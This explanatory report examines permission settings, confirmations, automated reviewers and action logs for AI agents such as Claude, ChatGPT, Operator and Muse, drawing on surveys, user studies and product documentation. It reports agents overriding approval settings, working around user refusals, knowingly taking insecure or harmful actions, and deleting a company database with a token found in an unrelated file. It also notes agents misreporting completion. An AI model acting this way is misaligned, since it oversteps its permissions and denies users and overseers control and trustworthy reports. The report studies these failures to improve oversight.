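Michael and Roesner of the University of Washington surveyed systems that let each user have their own rules. A provider can instead set one rule for everybody, such as letting agents send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer who books through a small travel agency, and it would still let an agent send the passport details of a customer who never wants them shared.

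Between April and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner found 30 works by following citations from influential papers and earlier surveys. They excluded nine that dealt with models on their own, applied the same rules to every user or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source system without a paper.

Michael and Roesner classified the systems by how much control the user has at each step. Some systems take no rules from the user, others accept plain language or offer a fixed menu, and one lets users write their own program as a rule. In the derivation step, a model may guess the rule from the context, a model or fixed code may translate the user's words, or the system may apply the user's rule exactly as written. The options for enforcement are much like those in the table above, but they also include code that a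 model writes to do the checking. Michael and Roesner don't count this code as deterministic if the model writes it afresh for each request, since a prompt injection could influence the result.

Most of the 21 systems pursue one or two of three aims: sparing the user effort, using formal rules, and enforcing rules deterministically. Twelve try to spare the user effort. Six of these accept rules in plain language, five predict them from the request or the context, and *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) predicts them from the user's earlier decisions. Eleven systems use formal rules, written in a notation with a fixed meaning so that a program can work out what they allow. Twelve use deterministic enforcement. The aims conflict because plain language is easy for the user but usually needs a model to interpret it, while formal rules must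 be more exact than most people can make them.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three. Their own lists cast some doubt on this, because one system, FORGE, appears under plain language, formal rules and deterministic enforcement. They don't discuss the overlap, and instead name AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the closest. AC4A is easy to use, but it lacks a fully defined formal notation, and each app supplies its own enforcement functions, which may use AI. PRUDENTIA has formal labels and deterministic enforcement but asks the user too often. The survey is therefore better evidence that the aims are hard to combine than that no system has combined them.

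None of the 21 systems comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly. Michael and Roesner think such a proof is worth attempting, because this code is a small part of an agent and the rest would then not have to be trusted. Only GAAP treats the provider itself as a possible threat. The others assume the provider is honest, so they offer little protection to a Muse user worried about what Meta might do with the credentials in its cloud.

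### Five commercial agents in May and June 2026

Michael and Roesner also tested what customers get from the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, ChatGPT's agent mode, and two desktop agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Using new accounts, they connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the experiment and gave the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then repeated tasks such as drafting and sending an email under every available setting.

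Four of the five relied at least partly on confirmations, requiring the user to approve a specific action just before the agent takes it. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest: it required confirmation before every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. This leaves the decision with the user, but people may stop reading requests that come too often.

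ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser that had no permission settings, and there it freely did things that needed approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision on certain sites. But OpenAI chose which actions and sites these safeguards covered, and users could not set stricter rules.

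The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but it created an email draft without asking when that action was set to "Needs approval". Claude had marked the request as needing no approval, according to the browser's log. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

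The problem is that an automated reviewer was making a decision that, according to the label, belonged to the user, even though a draft does little harm until someone sends it and a person who asks for one presumably wants it. Users who wanted to confirm every time had no setting for that and could only block the tool. Codex also had an automated reviewer, but it was off by default and had a visible switch. The switch applied to every tool in the session, so users couldn't let the reviewer handle files while approving email actions themselves.

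### What has changed since

OpenAI has retired agent mode, which ChatGPT Work replaced on 9 July, according to Spur, a customer-messaging software company. At launch, Work's cloud browser opened only public pages and stopped at any login, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It can now use sites that need an account. Under OpenAI's current instructions, users approve website access if ChatGPT asks, sign in through a secure form and review any requests for confirmation. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* adds that a separate model checks the sign-in request for phishing. Users have more say than they did with agent mode, but ChatGPT decides when to request these confirmations, rather than following rules the user sets.

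ChatGPT no longer has to ask before every action in a connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, which depend on the account and the app: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". Users can set a different level for each connected account. The third level is closest to the inbox rule, since OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an email and deleting a file. But none of the four levels means "never", and higher-risk actions "may require confirmation or be denied".

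Anthropic has made its automated reviewer the default. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, introduced a mode in which Claude makes permission decisions for the user in Anthropic's coding agent. In August, this mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would become the default a week later in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users can switch to Manual mode, in which Claude asks before it acts.

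The label "Needs approval" is still in use. According to *Modes and Governance*, a training page for Claude users, Claude asks before using tools with this label in Manual mode but decides for itself in Auto mode. Hartherz gives the same warning in *Claude*, a short guide for developers. Claude therefore now does by default what it did without notice in June, although this can be turned off. Nobody appears to have repeated the walkthrough, and it is unclear whether Claude still creates drafts unasked in Manual mode.

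A tool set to "Blocked", by contrast, stays blocked in every mode. A Claude user can get close to the inbox rule by blocking the tools that delete and send. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, rules that deny an action in Claude Code also apply in every mode, even the one that skips other checks. Some limits don't depend on the user's settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids the browser agent to make purchases or permanently delete emails in any mode. The guide does not explain whether fixed code or the model's training enforces this.

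Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that people are poor reviewers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, with one ordinary approval request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. A well-trained model can also recognise a dangerous command from its text and context. Many decisions about email, such as whether to send a cousin the details of a family reunion, are harder to judge that way.

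### When users write the rules themselves

Yan tested the main alternatives on everyday tasks in August 2026. The participants were American residents aged 18 to 90 who did not work in the software industry. Yan recruited them through UserTesting and paid them $10 each for a session of about 11 minutes. Yan kept 113 of the 121 complete submissions after applying preregistered exclusions.

Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and messages. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a requested ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages. The study compared three designs:

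- **Confirmation:** participants allowed or denied every action.
- **Automated reviewer:** a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant.
- **Own rules:** participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

One might expect people to be best protected by rules they wrote themselves. In fact, those participants blocked the least overreach:

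| | Confirmation | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Confirmations per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After adjustment, own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than confirmation (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from confirmation remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed 94.1% of the necessary actions with confirmation and 96.9% with the automated reviewer. Completion was also high with own rules, where "never" blocked only 11 of 385 necessary actions. The rules cut the number of confirmations by about 40% compared with asking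 every time, but the saving of about 13 seconds per person was not statistically reliable.

The rules protected people so little because most of them left the decision to participants each time an action came up. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Under "ask" rules, they approved 133 of 199 overreach actions (67%). Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Participants in the confirmation group approved only 40% of the same seven actions.

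Part of that gap exists because people who chose "never" for private information no longer saw requests to read private messages, so the remaining participants were probably more permissive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant read private messages for 19 of all 35 people (54%) in the own-rules group, compared with 12 of 34 (35%) in the confirmation group. Participants may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, since Yan didn't collect their reasons.

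For the private-information category, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", although "never" would not have blocked any necessary action. They couldn't know in advance what they would need, and a person who needs an agent to find a hotel address in a private message next week has good reason not to rule out that access.

The automated reviewer was better at spotting overreach than the table suggests. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. However, Yan generated the reviewer's decision on each action once, before the study, and used it for every participant, so a perfect score on seven actions is weak evidence of how reliable such a reviewer would be.

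Some of the actions that Yan counts as overreach are acceptable to users. All 31 participants who were asked, under their rules, to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and many travellers would be glad of the call. A user who understands a request and approves it has agreed to the action, even if it was not part of the task. But some approvals look like lapses. In 56 cases, participants were asked to confirm an action after answering "never" to a similar example before the task, and they approved 24 of them. They also felt no less in control than the other groups, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

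The study has other limitations. The day was scripted and involved no real money or messages, and the four broad categories may have pushed people towards "ask". Nineteen of the 35 participants with their own rules joined after random assignment had ended. Yan repeated the analysis without these late recruits and found slightly larger differences in the same direction, so they are unlikely to have produced the result.

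Yan distinguishes between what the task requires and what the user is generally willing to permit. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners likewise cared whether an action matched what they wanted as well as whether the settings allowed it. A standing permission to spend money misses this distinction because it treats an airport ride the user requested the same as a lounge pass they didn't. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the user's repeated decisions. After the user approves several messages to the same person, the agent could offer to stop asking about that person while still asking about new recipients.

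Such rules can go wrong too. Janus is a test system in which researchers can build different ways of involving the user and run them automatically on the same tasks. One Janus design turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that in its tests a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. Brigham and colleagues compared six designs in three scenarios, using three kinds of simulated user to answer the requests. They found that input from users can greatly improve privacy and security and that help from AI can make the decisions less tiring, but no design was best in every scenario. But the benefit of asking depends on how people answer, and Yan's participants approved two thirds of the overreaching requests that their own rules referred to them. Real users may therefore gain less from being involved than the simulated ones did.

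## Human oversight while the agent is working

Most of the rules Yan's participants wrote only postponed the decision, so the participants' protection depended on what they did while the agent was running. Oversight is what a person or a second model does during a task to notice and prevent wrong actions. Providers often promise that the user stays in control, but that promise covers several forms of oversight that work in different ways.

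When an agent asks for confirmation, it doesn't act unless the user approves. Watching the agent's steps is a weaker form of oversight because the agent doesn't wait, so a wrong action goes through unless the user steps in quickly enough. In a takeover, the agent pauses while the user operates the browser. With an automated reviewer, the user may never learn that a decision was needed.

### From Operator to current products

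OpenAI designed Operator's safeguards around how much harm an action could do and how easily the user could undo it. Operator was supposed to refuse the riskiest tasks, such as bank transfers and share purchases, and in a test on synthetic examples it refused 94% of them. It had to ask the user before taking less dangerous actions, such as placing an order, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks in 20 categories, and on average Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

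OpenAI's Operator uses both watching and takeover. Its watch mode pauses the agent on email sites, and it hands the browser to the user for passwords. A separate model that checked for prompt injections raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, about one in 300, few enough that users would have had little reason to start ignoring them.

OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and found 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of these within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but did not explain how it reached that figure.

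In May 2025, OpenAI gave Operator a new model trained on extra examples of when to ask the user and when to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). Because this behavior is learned, the model can fail to ask. ChatGPT agent kept a similar mix of safeguards. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT*, users had to actively supervise the agent when it sent an email, and they could interrupt it or take over the browser at any point.

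Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, also has Manual and Auto modes, and Auto is the default in the newer version of its side panel. In a third mode, Skip, Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic's help page does list a few steps that need the user's permission in every mode, such as entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to consider switching to Manual, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name, which covers much of what people want a personal agent to do.

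### The arithmetic of confirmations

A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent asks and the user then refuses:

P(stopped) = P(agent asks) × P(user refuses, if asked)

Both probabilities refer to harmful actions only. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works:

| Invented example | Agent asks before a harmful action | User refuses when asked | Harmful actions stopped |
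|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks only about actions it considers risky | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Agent asks about everything, user stays alert | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent asks about everything, user gets tired | 100% | 30% | 30% |

In this example, asking about everything helps only if the user still refuses more than 48% of the harmful actions. Below that, the extra prompts reduce the number of harmful actions stopped. Raising the share of harmful actions the agent asks about from 80% to 100% can improve the result by at most a quarter, while the share of those the user refuses can fall almost to zero.

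The formula also gives a rough check on OpenAI's estimate. If Operator asked before 92% of risky actions and confirmations removed 90% of the risk, users must have refused about 98% of the mistaken actions they were asked about (0.90 / 0.92). The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is inexact, but the estimate seems to depend on users catching nearly every mistake. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the actions that overreached. At that rate, Operator's confirmations would have stopped about 55% of harmful actions. But Yan's participants may have approved some overreach because they welcomed it, and they would probably have been stricter about an email to the wrong person.

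Oversight also requires the agent to abide by the user's refusals. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals. An agent that looks for another route after a refusal may find an acceptable one, but the user can't always tell whether it has.

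### Prompt fatigue

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the tool's permission requests, though it gave a figure of 93% in an earlier post. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is more telling than the approval rates, and it reduces the second factor in the formula by roughly 70%. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the commands, so part of the drop could reflect differences between people with short and long sessions.

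The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research which found that few people pay attention to or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app. People also tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Warnings can still work, but how well depends strongly on their design.

Agents add prompts that are hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that work with files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, one agent asked for permission to run a setup script with a routine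 name, but approving it meant approving whatever code the script contained. Some reports involved both problems, which are connected because people have little reason to keep reading uninformative prompts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* gives the fullest account of how people handle these requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, stopped reading the agent's work and only tested whether it ran.

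But their attention didn't fade equally for all requests. Of them, 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. This suggests that people save their attention for requests that seem risky, which works as long as they can recognize the dangerous ones.

The participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. They also know more about software than most people who use a shopping agent, and some could rely on backups or a closed test environment. A consumer who has sent the wrong message to a landlord has no such protection. Salerno and colleagues warn providers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue or time pressure. An agent that learns from a tired user's clicks may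 stop asking for approval, even though the user never meant to give lasting permission.

People may not notice the lapse. In interviews and other preliminary work with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe times when they had supervised an AI less closely, but they hadn't necessarily recognised it at the time. This may be why Yan's participants felt equally in control whichever design they used.

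### What people see when they watch

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether watching an agent work protects ordinary users from dark patterns. These are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built websites with 16 dark patterns and recruited 22 adults, who were not told what the study was about. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others by watching recordings of its runs. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

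People were generally better at avoiding tricks when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone. The share who avoided the trick rose for ten patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. For bad defaults, such as a pre-ticked box, the share rose from 33% to 80%. Participants often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, so they could avoid a trick without noticing it.

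Some of the credit belongs to Operator. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the ones where a human decision mattered most, and the results for them are mixed:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
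| Bad defaults | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The 22 participants were split between the two conditions, so each percentage is based on about a dozen people and the smaller differences mean little. Still, most supervisors missed the hidden information, and most accepted an account they shouldn't have needed.

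People also noticed less when supervising the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing something. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The setup was somewhat artificial because participants watched recordings and could not correct the agent or lose any money.

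Taking over from an agent requires more effort than a click, but users do it for good reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users stepped in when an agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or struggled with a complicated site. They also stepped in when it went against a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some took over in advance to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Users have to be present to do any of this, and they have few chances to notice a mistake when an agent like Muse keeps working after they close the app.

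### What supervision has to catch

Agents can make serious mistakes even when the user's request is harmless. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency of computer-use agents to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for a simulated desktop computer, 30 for each of three patterns of this behaviour, and gave nine models up to 15 steps to complete each task. Another model judged whether the agent had set out to take the undesirable action and whether it had completed it. On a sample of 48 runs, this judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time.

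| Pattern | Example | Agent set out to do it | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that appears only in context | Post the text of a file as a comment, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Missing details | Run the script that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the wrong one deletes the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | Protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
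| Average | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Completion was lowest in the third group partly because nearly half of its tasks were impossible. The rate of setting out on the wrong course ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. It was 73.3% for OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, a model built for operating computers, and 85.5% for GPT-5.

These rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in daily use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably brought out the behaviour. The study does show how the failures happen. In some runs the model worked out where to click without considering whether it should. In others it recognised the danger and went ahead anyway. One model wrote that opening the files to everyone was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Telling the models to reflect before each step lowered the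 average rate from 80.8% to 61.4%. For Claude Opus 4 the rate fell to 21.1%, so the same instruction can help one model far more than another.

This is a problem for confirmation prompts because the action matches the user's request. In one of the tasks, the user asks the agent to share agenda notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. The prompt "Send the agenda to your colleagues?" would only repeat the request. To catch the mistake, the user would have to open the file or see the private notes in the prompt.

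The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in tests that imitated browsing and office work. Newer models seem to be improving, but the problem remains. *SEAM* (2026), published in November, tested agents on tasks where the fact that made an action harmful to someone appeared on a different screen from the action. When the task required agents to go through the screen showing that fact, DeepSeek agents opened it in every run, but between 39% and 87% of runs still ended with the harmful action. Agents that went ahead almost never told the user about the problem, so a user relying on the agent to raise concerns would not have been warned in most of these cases.

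### A model in the user's place

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired. In the test with planted commands, Anthropic's reviewer blocked them at the same rate however long the session lasted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Some actions, such as reading files, go through without a check. For the rest, a quick filter blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reasons more carefully about what the filter caught. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't reach it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

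The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though that is a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It took a request to clean something up, or one earlier approval, as consent to a much more drastic step. Deciding whether Matt Robb's "always allow" covered his home address requires the same kind of judgement.

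Anthropic concedes that switching to an automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, but it later argued that few people check that carefully. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work. The figures also come from Anthropic, which sells the reviewer, and they concern programming.

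### Ask seldom or ask always

The best argument for constant approval is that nobody knows in advance which action will be harmful. An agent that asks only about risky actions has to recognise them, and Operator failed to ask in 8% of the cases where it should have. Yan's participants blocked the most overreach when they had to approve all 18 actions, and it took them only about 22 seconds longer than working with an automated reviewer. Some people also want to decide each time, including the 22.4% in the practitioner survey who refused to give blanket permission.

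But an agent can generate far more than 18 decisions in a day of real use, and Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50. Constant approval therefore suits a short, high-stakes task better than an agent that runs all week. For longer work, the evidence supports fewer confirmations, placed before actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. Tang and colleagues found that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it, for instance before placing an order.

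An agent can ask for fewer confirmations and still ask for some before the end of the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, since an early mistake can otherwise spoil everything that follows.

What the agent asks about also matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for individual actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan because they wanted something different, not because they spotted a danger. Still, they evidently engage with plans, perhaps because they can compare them with what they had in mind. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from user-reported failures. It proposes that interfaces show how an agent has understood its task, so that users oversee changes to what they have delegated instead of approving single actions. Claude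 in Chrome has moved away from this approach. Its older side panel presented a plan with the websites Claude would use, but the newer one starts work without a plan to approve.

A good confirmation prompt would also have to show the user what they need to decide. For Robb's keyboard, it would have shown the buyer's offer, the address the agent was about to send and the pickup time. One such prompt before the agent closed the deal would probably have protected him better than a dozen prompts about reading messages and opening listings.

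### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The Act does not require confirmation before every action, and constant prompts could even undermine the requirement on automation bias.

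Most consumer agents probably fall outside this duty. A system is high-risk mainly because its intended use is on the Act's list, which includes hiring and credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Buying shoes and answering private email are not on the list. It is less clear how the Act applies to a general-purpose agent that can do a listed task, such as ranking job applicants, if its provider doesn't advertise that use. The Act also requires those who use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, among other duties, but it exempts individuals who use them for personal, non-professional purposes.

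The duty does not apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

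## Records of what the agent did

Matt Robb found out why Muse had given away his address only after a stranger came to his house. People who don't watch their agent have to rely on records to learn what it did. These records include histories, audit trails, monitoring data and the agent's memory, which serve different people and can't replace one another.

### Four kinds of record

An agent's history is a record for the user. ChatGPT agent, for example, kept the chat and the agent's browsing history and screenshots together in the conversation, so users could scroll back through a task. They could also delete any conversation.

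An audit trail is for someone who has reason to doubt the user or the provider, such as a court, a regulator or a bank handling a disputed payment. It should list every relevant action in order, and nobody with a stake in the outcome should be able to alter it, so a history that the user can delete is not enough. OpenAI's compliance log for companies also fell short, because it included conversations with ChatGPT agent but not the agent's individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer or its requests to apps. An employer could see from the log that someone had asked the agent to update a customer's file, but not which fields the agent had changed.

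The provider collects monitoring data to detect abuse, attacks and faults. Users normally can't read it, and it may include copies of items they have deleted from their own history.

An agent's memory stores information that may help with later tasks, such as the user's shoe size. It is a poor record of what the agent did because the information useful for later tasks often doesn't include what happened in earlier ones. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may not include every detail that the model can draw on. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place, and deleting the memory doesn't delete past chats.

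### What one entry should contain

A useful entry lets an outsider reconstruct a single action. It needs the user's instruction, the permission in force, what the agent saw, what it did, the result, and whether a person approved. Meta (2026) promises that Muse will ask for approval before it makes a purchase. For a similar agent, the entry for a pair of shoes might look like this (all the details are invented):

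| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 19:38 to 19:42 |
| Instruction | "Buy the grey running shoes I saved, size 42, for under $120" |
| Permission in force | Browse shops without asking; ask before every payment (set by the user on 2 November) |
| What the agent saw | Checkout page: shoes $114, delivery $9, total $123 (screenshot 17) |
| What the agent did | Asked "Pay $123, including $9 delivery? This is $3 over your limit", then clicked "Place order" after approval |
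| Approval | The user pressed "Approve" on their phone at 19:41 |
| Result | The shop confirmed order 58213 and charged a one-time card $123 |

The purchase exceeded the user's limit, so without the approval field the agent would appear to have overreached. The field also has to show who or what gave the approval, because an automated reviewer or a standing permission can approve an action instead of the user. Michael and Roesner could tell that Claude had marked their email draft as needing no approval only by checking the browser's log.

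The record has to show the permission that applied when the agent acted. Suppose a user allowed all payments on 14 November, the agent made one that day, and the user switched the setting to "ask" the next day. Someone who checked only the current settings would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored a rule. The record of whether the purchase went through should come from the shop, since an agent can report that it has finished when it hasn't.

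Logs need separate fields for an agent's instructions and its access permissions because the two can conflict. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a workplace case from April in which a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. The company had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the agent found an access token in an unrelated file, and the token allowed the deletion. A log would have to record both the rules and the token's permissions to show that the agent had access to do something it was forbidden to do.

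The agent then wrote a confession listing the principles it had broken. Such an account cannot replace a log, because the model writes it afterwards and can get it wrong, as Muse did when it made up an explanation for reading notifications on a Mac.

### When the agent's acts look like the user's

A shop's server typically records which account placed an order, when, and from what browser and network address. If an agent works in the user's own browser, the recorded account, browser and address are the user's. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a Chrome extension that lets ChatGPT work this way, with the user's existing profile, cookies and signed-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* includes the example of filling out a form on a site where the user is already signed in. The site may detect unusually fast or regular typing, but its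 ordinary log will record the form as submitted by the user.

A cloud browser only partly separates the agent's actions from the user's, because the user signs in there to the same account. To an online shop, the agent looks like a customer using a new device.

A computer's operating system treats a program as acting for the account that started it, which is normally the owner's, so a file the agent deletes can look like one the owner deleted.

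Anyone reading Muse's "Yep, I'm here!" in the thread with the buyer would conclude that Robb had lied. A user in that position can't easily prove that the agent sent the message. Users can also falsely blame the agent for purchases they regret. The provider's log could settle either kind of dispute, but the provider may have a stake in the outcome, as Meta might in a sale on its own marketplace.

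*From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* proposes that a device treat the agent as a separate user, with its own account and home folder. The system could then record the agent's actions under that account. The agent could open other folders or run commands only if they were on an approved list, and it would never have administrator rights. All its internet traffic would pass through a proxy, a program that allows only listed destinations and can log each request. Unix and Linux systems already have the tools for this setup.

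The proposal would also change the apps. When a person clicks "Send" in a mail program, the program runs a function. The program would offer some of its functions directly to agents, and a broker in the operating system would pass on the commands, check permissions and keep the audit trail. An app could give agents a command for saving a draft but none for sending it.

This would require the most work from app developers, who would have to build and maintain a second way into their products. According to the proposal, developers would gain control over what agents can reach in return for the extra work, and apps without such an interface would lose users to those that have one. That incentive is weaker than it sounds because, by the proposal's own account, many platforms regard their users' content as a core asset and have strong reasons to restrict agents, and platforms that can recognise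 agents can also block them.

Users would also have to guess which folders the agent needs, as they do with Apple's new folder limits, and they would lose the main advantage of screen control, which is that it works with software nobody has adapted for agents. The proposal reports no trial of the design, so it is unknown how much less useful an agent would be.

Giving the agent a separate account on a laptop does not change the bank's records if the agent logs in to the bank as the user. To record the agent's actions separately, the bank would have to accept the agent under a separate identity. Connectors, which identify the caller as a program, come closest to this today.

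### Screenshots as evidence and as a risk

In the hypothetical purchase, screenshot 17 would show whether the delivery charge was on the page, but it would probably also show the user's home address. If the agent were controlling the user's own screen, the screenshot might also include a message from a friend who had not agreed to be recorded.

Keeping only the text of each entry would expose less than keeping images of the screen too. But the agent writes that text from its own reading of the page, so the entry repeats any misreading. When Operator misread a long string on the screen, for example, it would have logged the wrong string. An image provides an independent check on the agent, so it's hard to give up entirely. A provider could keep images only for steps such as payments, or store them on the user's device.

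ChatGPT agent took screenshots only of the virtual browser window, and took none while the user was in control. That protected passwords but left a gap in the evidence. If a user changed the delivery address during a takeover and later forgot, no screenshot would show that the agent hadn't done it.

Any store of images can leak. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported on one such leak. It involved images from people's chats, but a leak of an agent's screenshots could expose inboxes and bank pages.

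Deleting records can also do harm, sometimes to the people it protects. Robb's buyer might well want Meta to erase his messages, yet he would need them to complain about the false one. The same problem arises with a system that OpenAI previewed for business customers in August. Willing (2026) explains in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that the system lets OpenAI monitor for risky activity while still allowing the provider to discard data immediately after processing it. Because the provider keeps little data that could leak, it also has little to show a customer who asks what happened.

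### How long providers keep records, and who sees them

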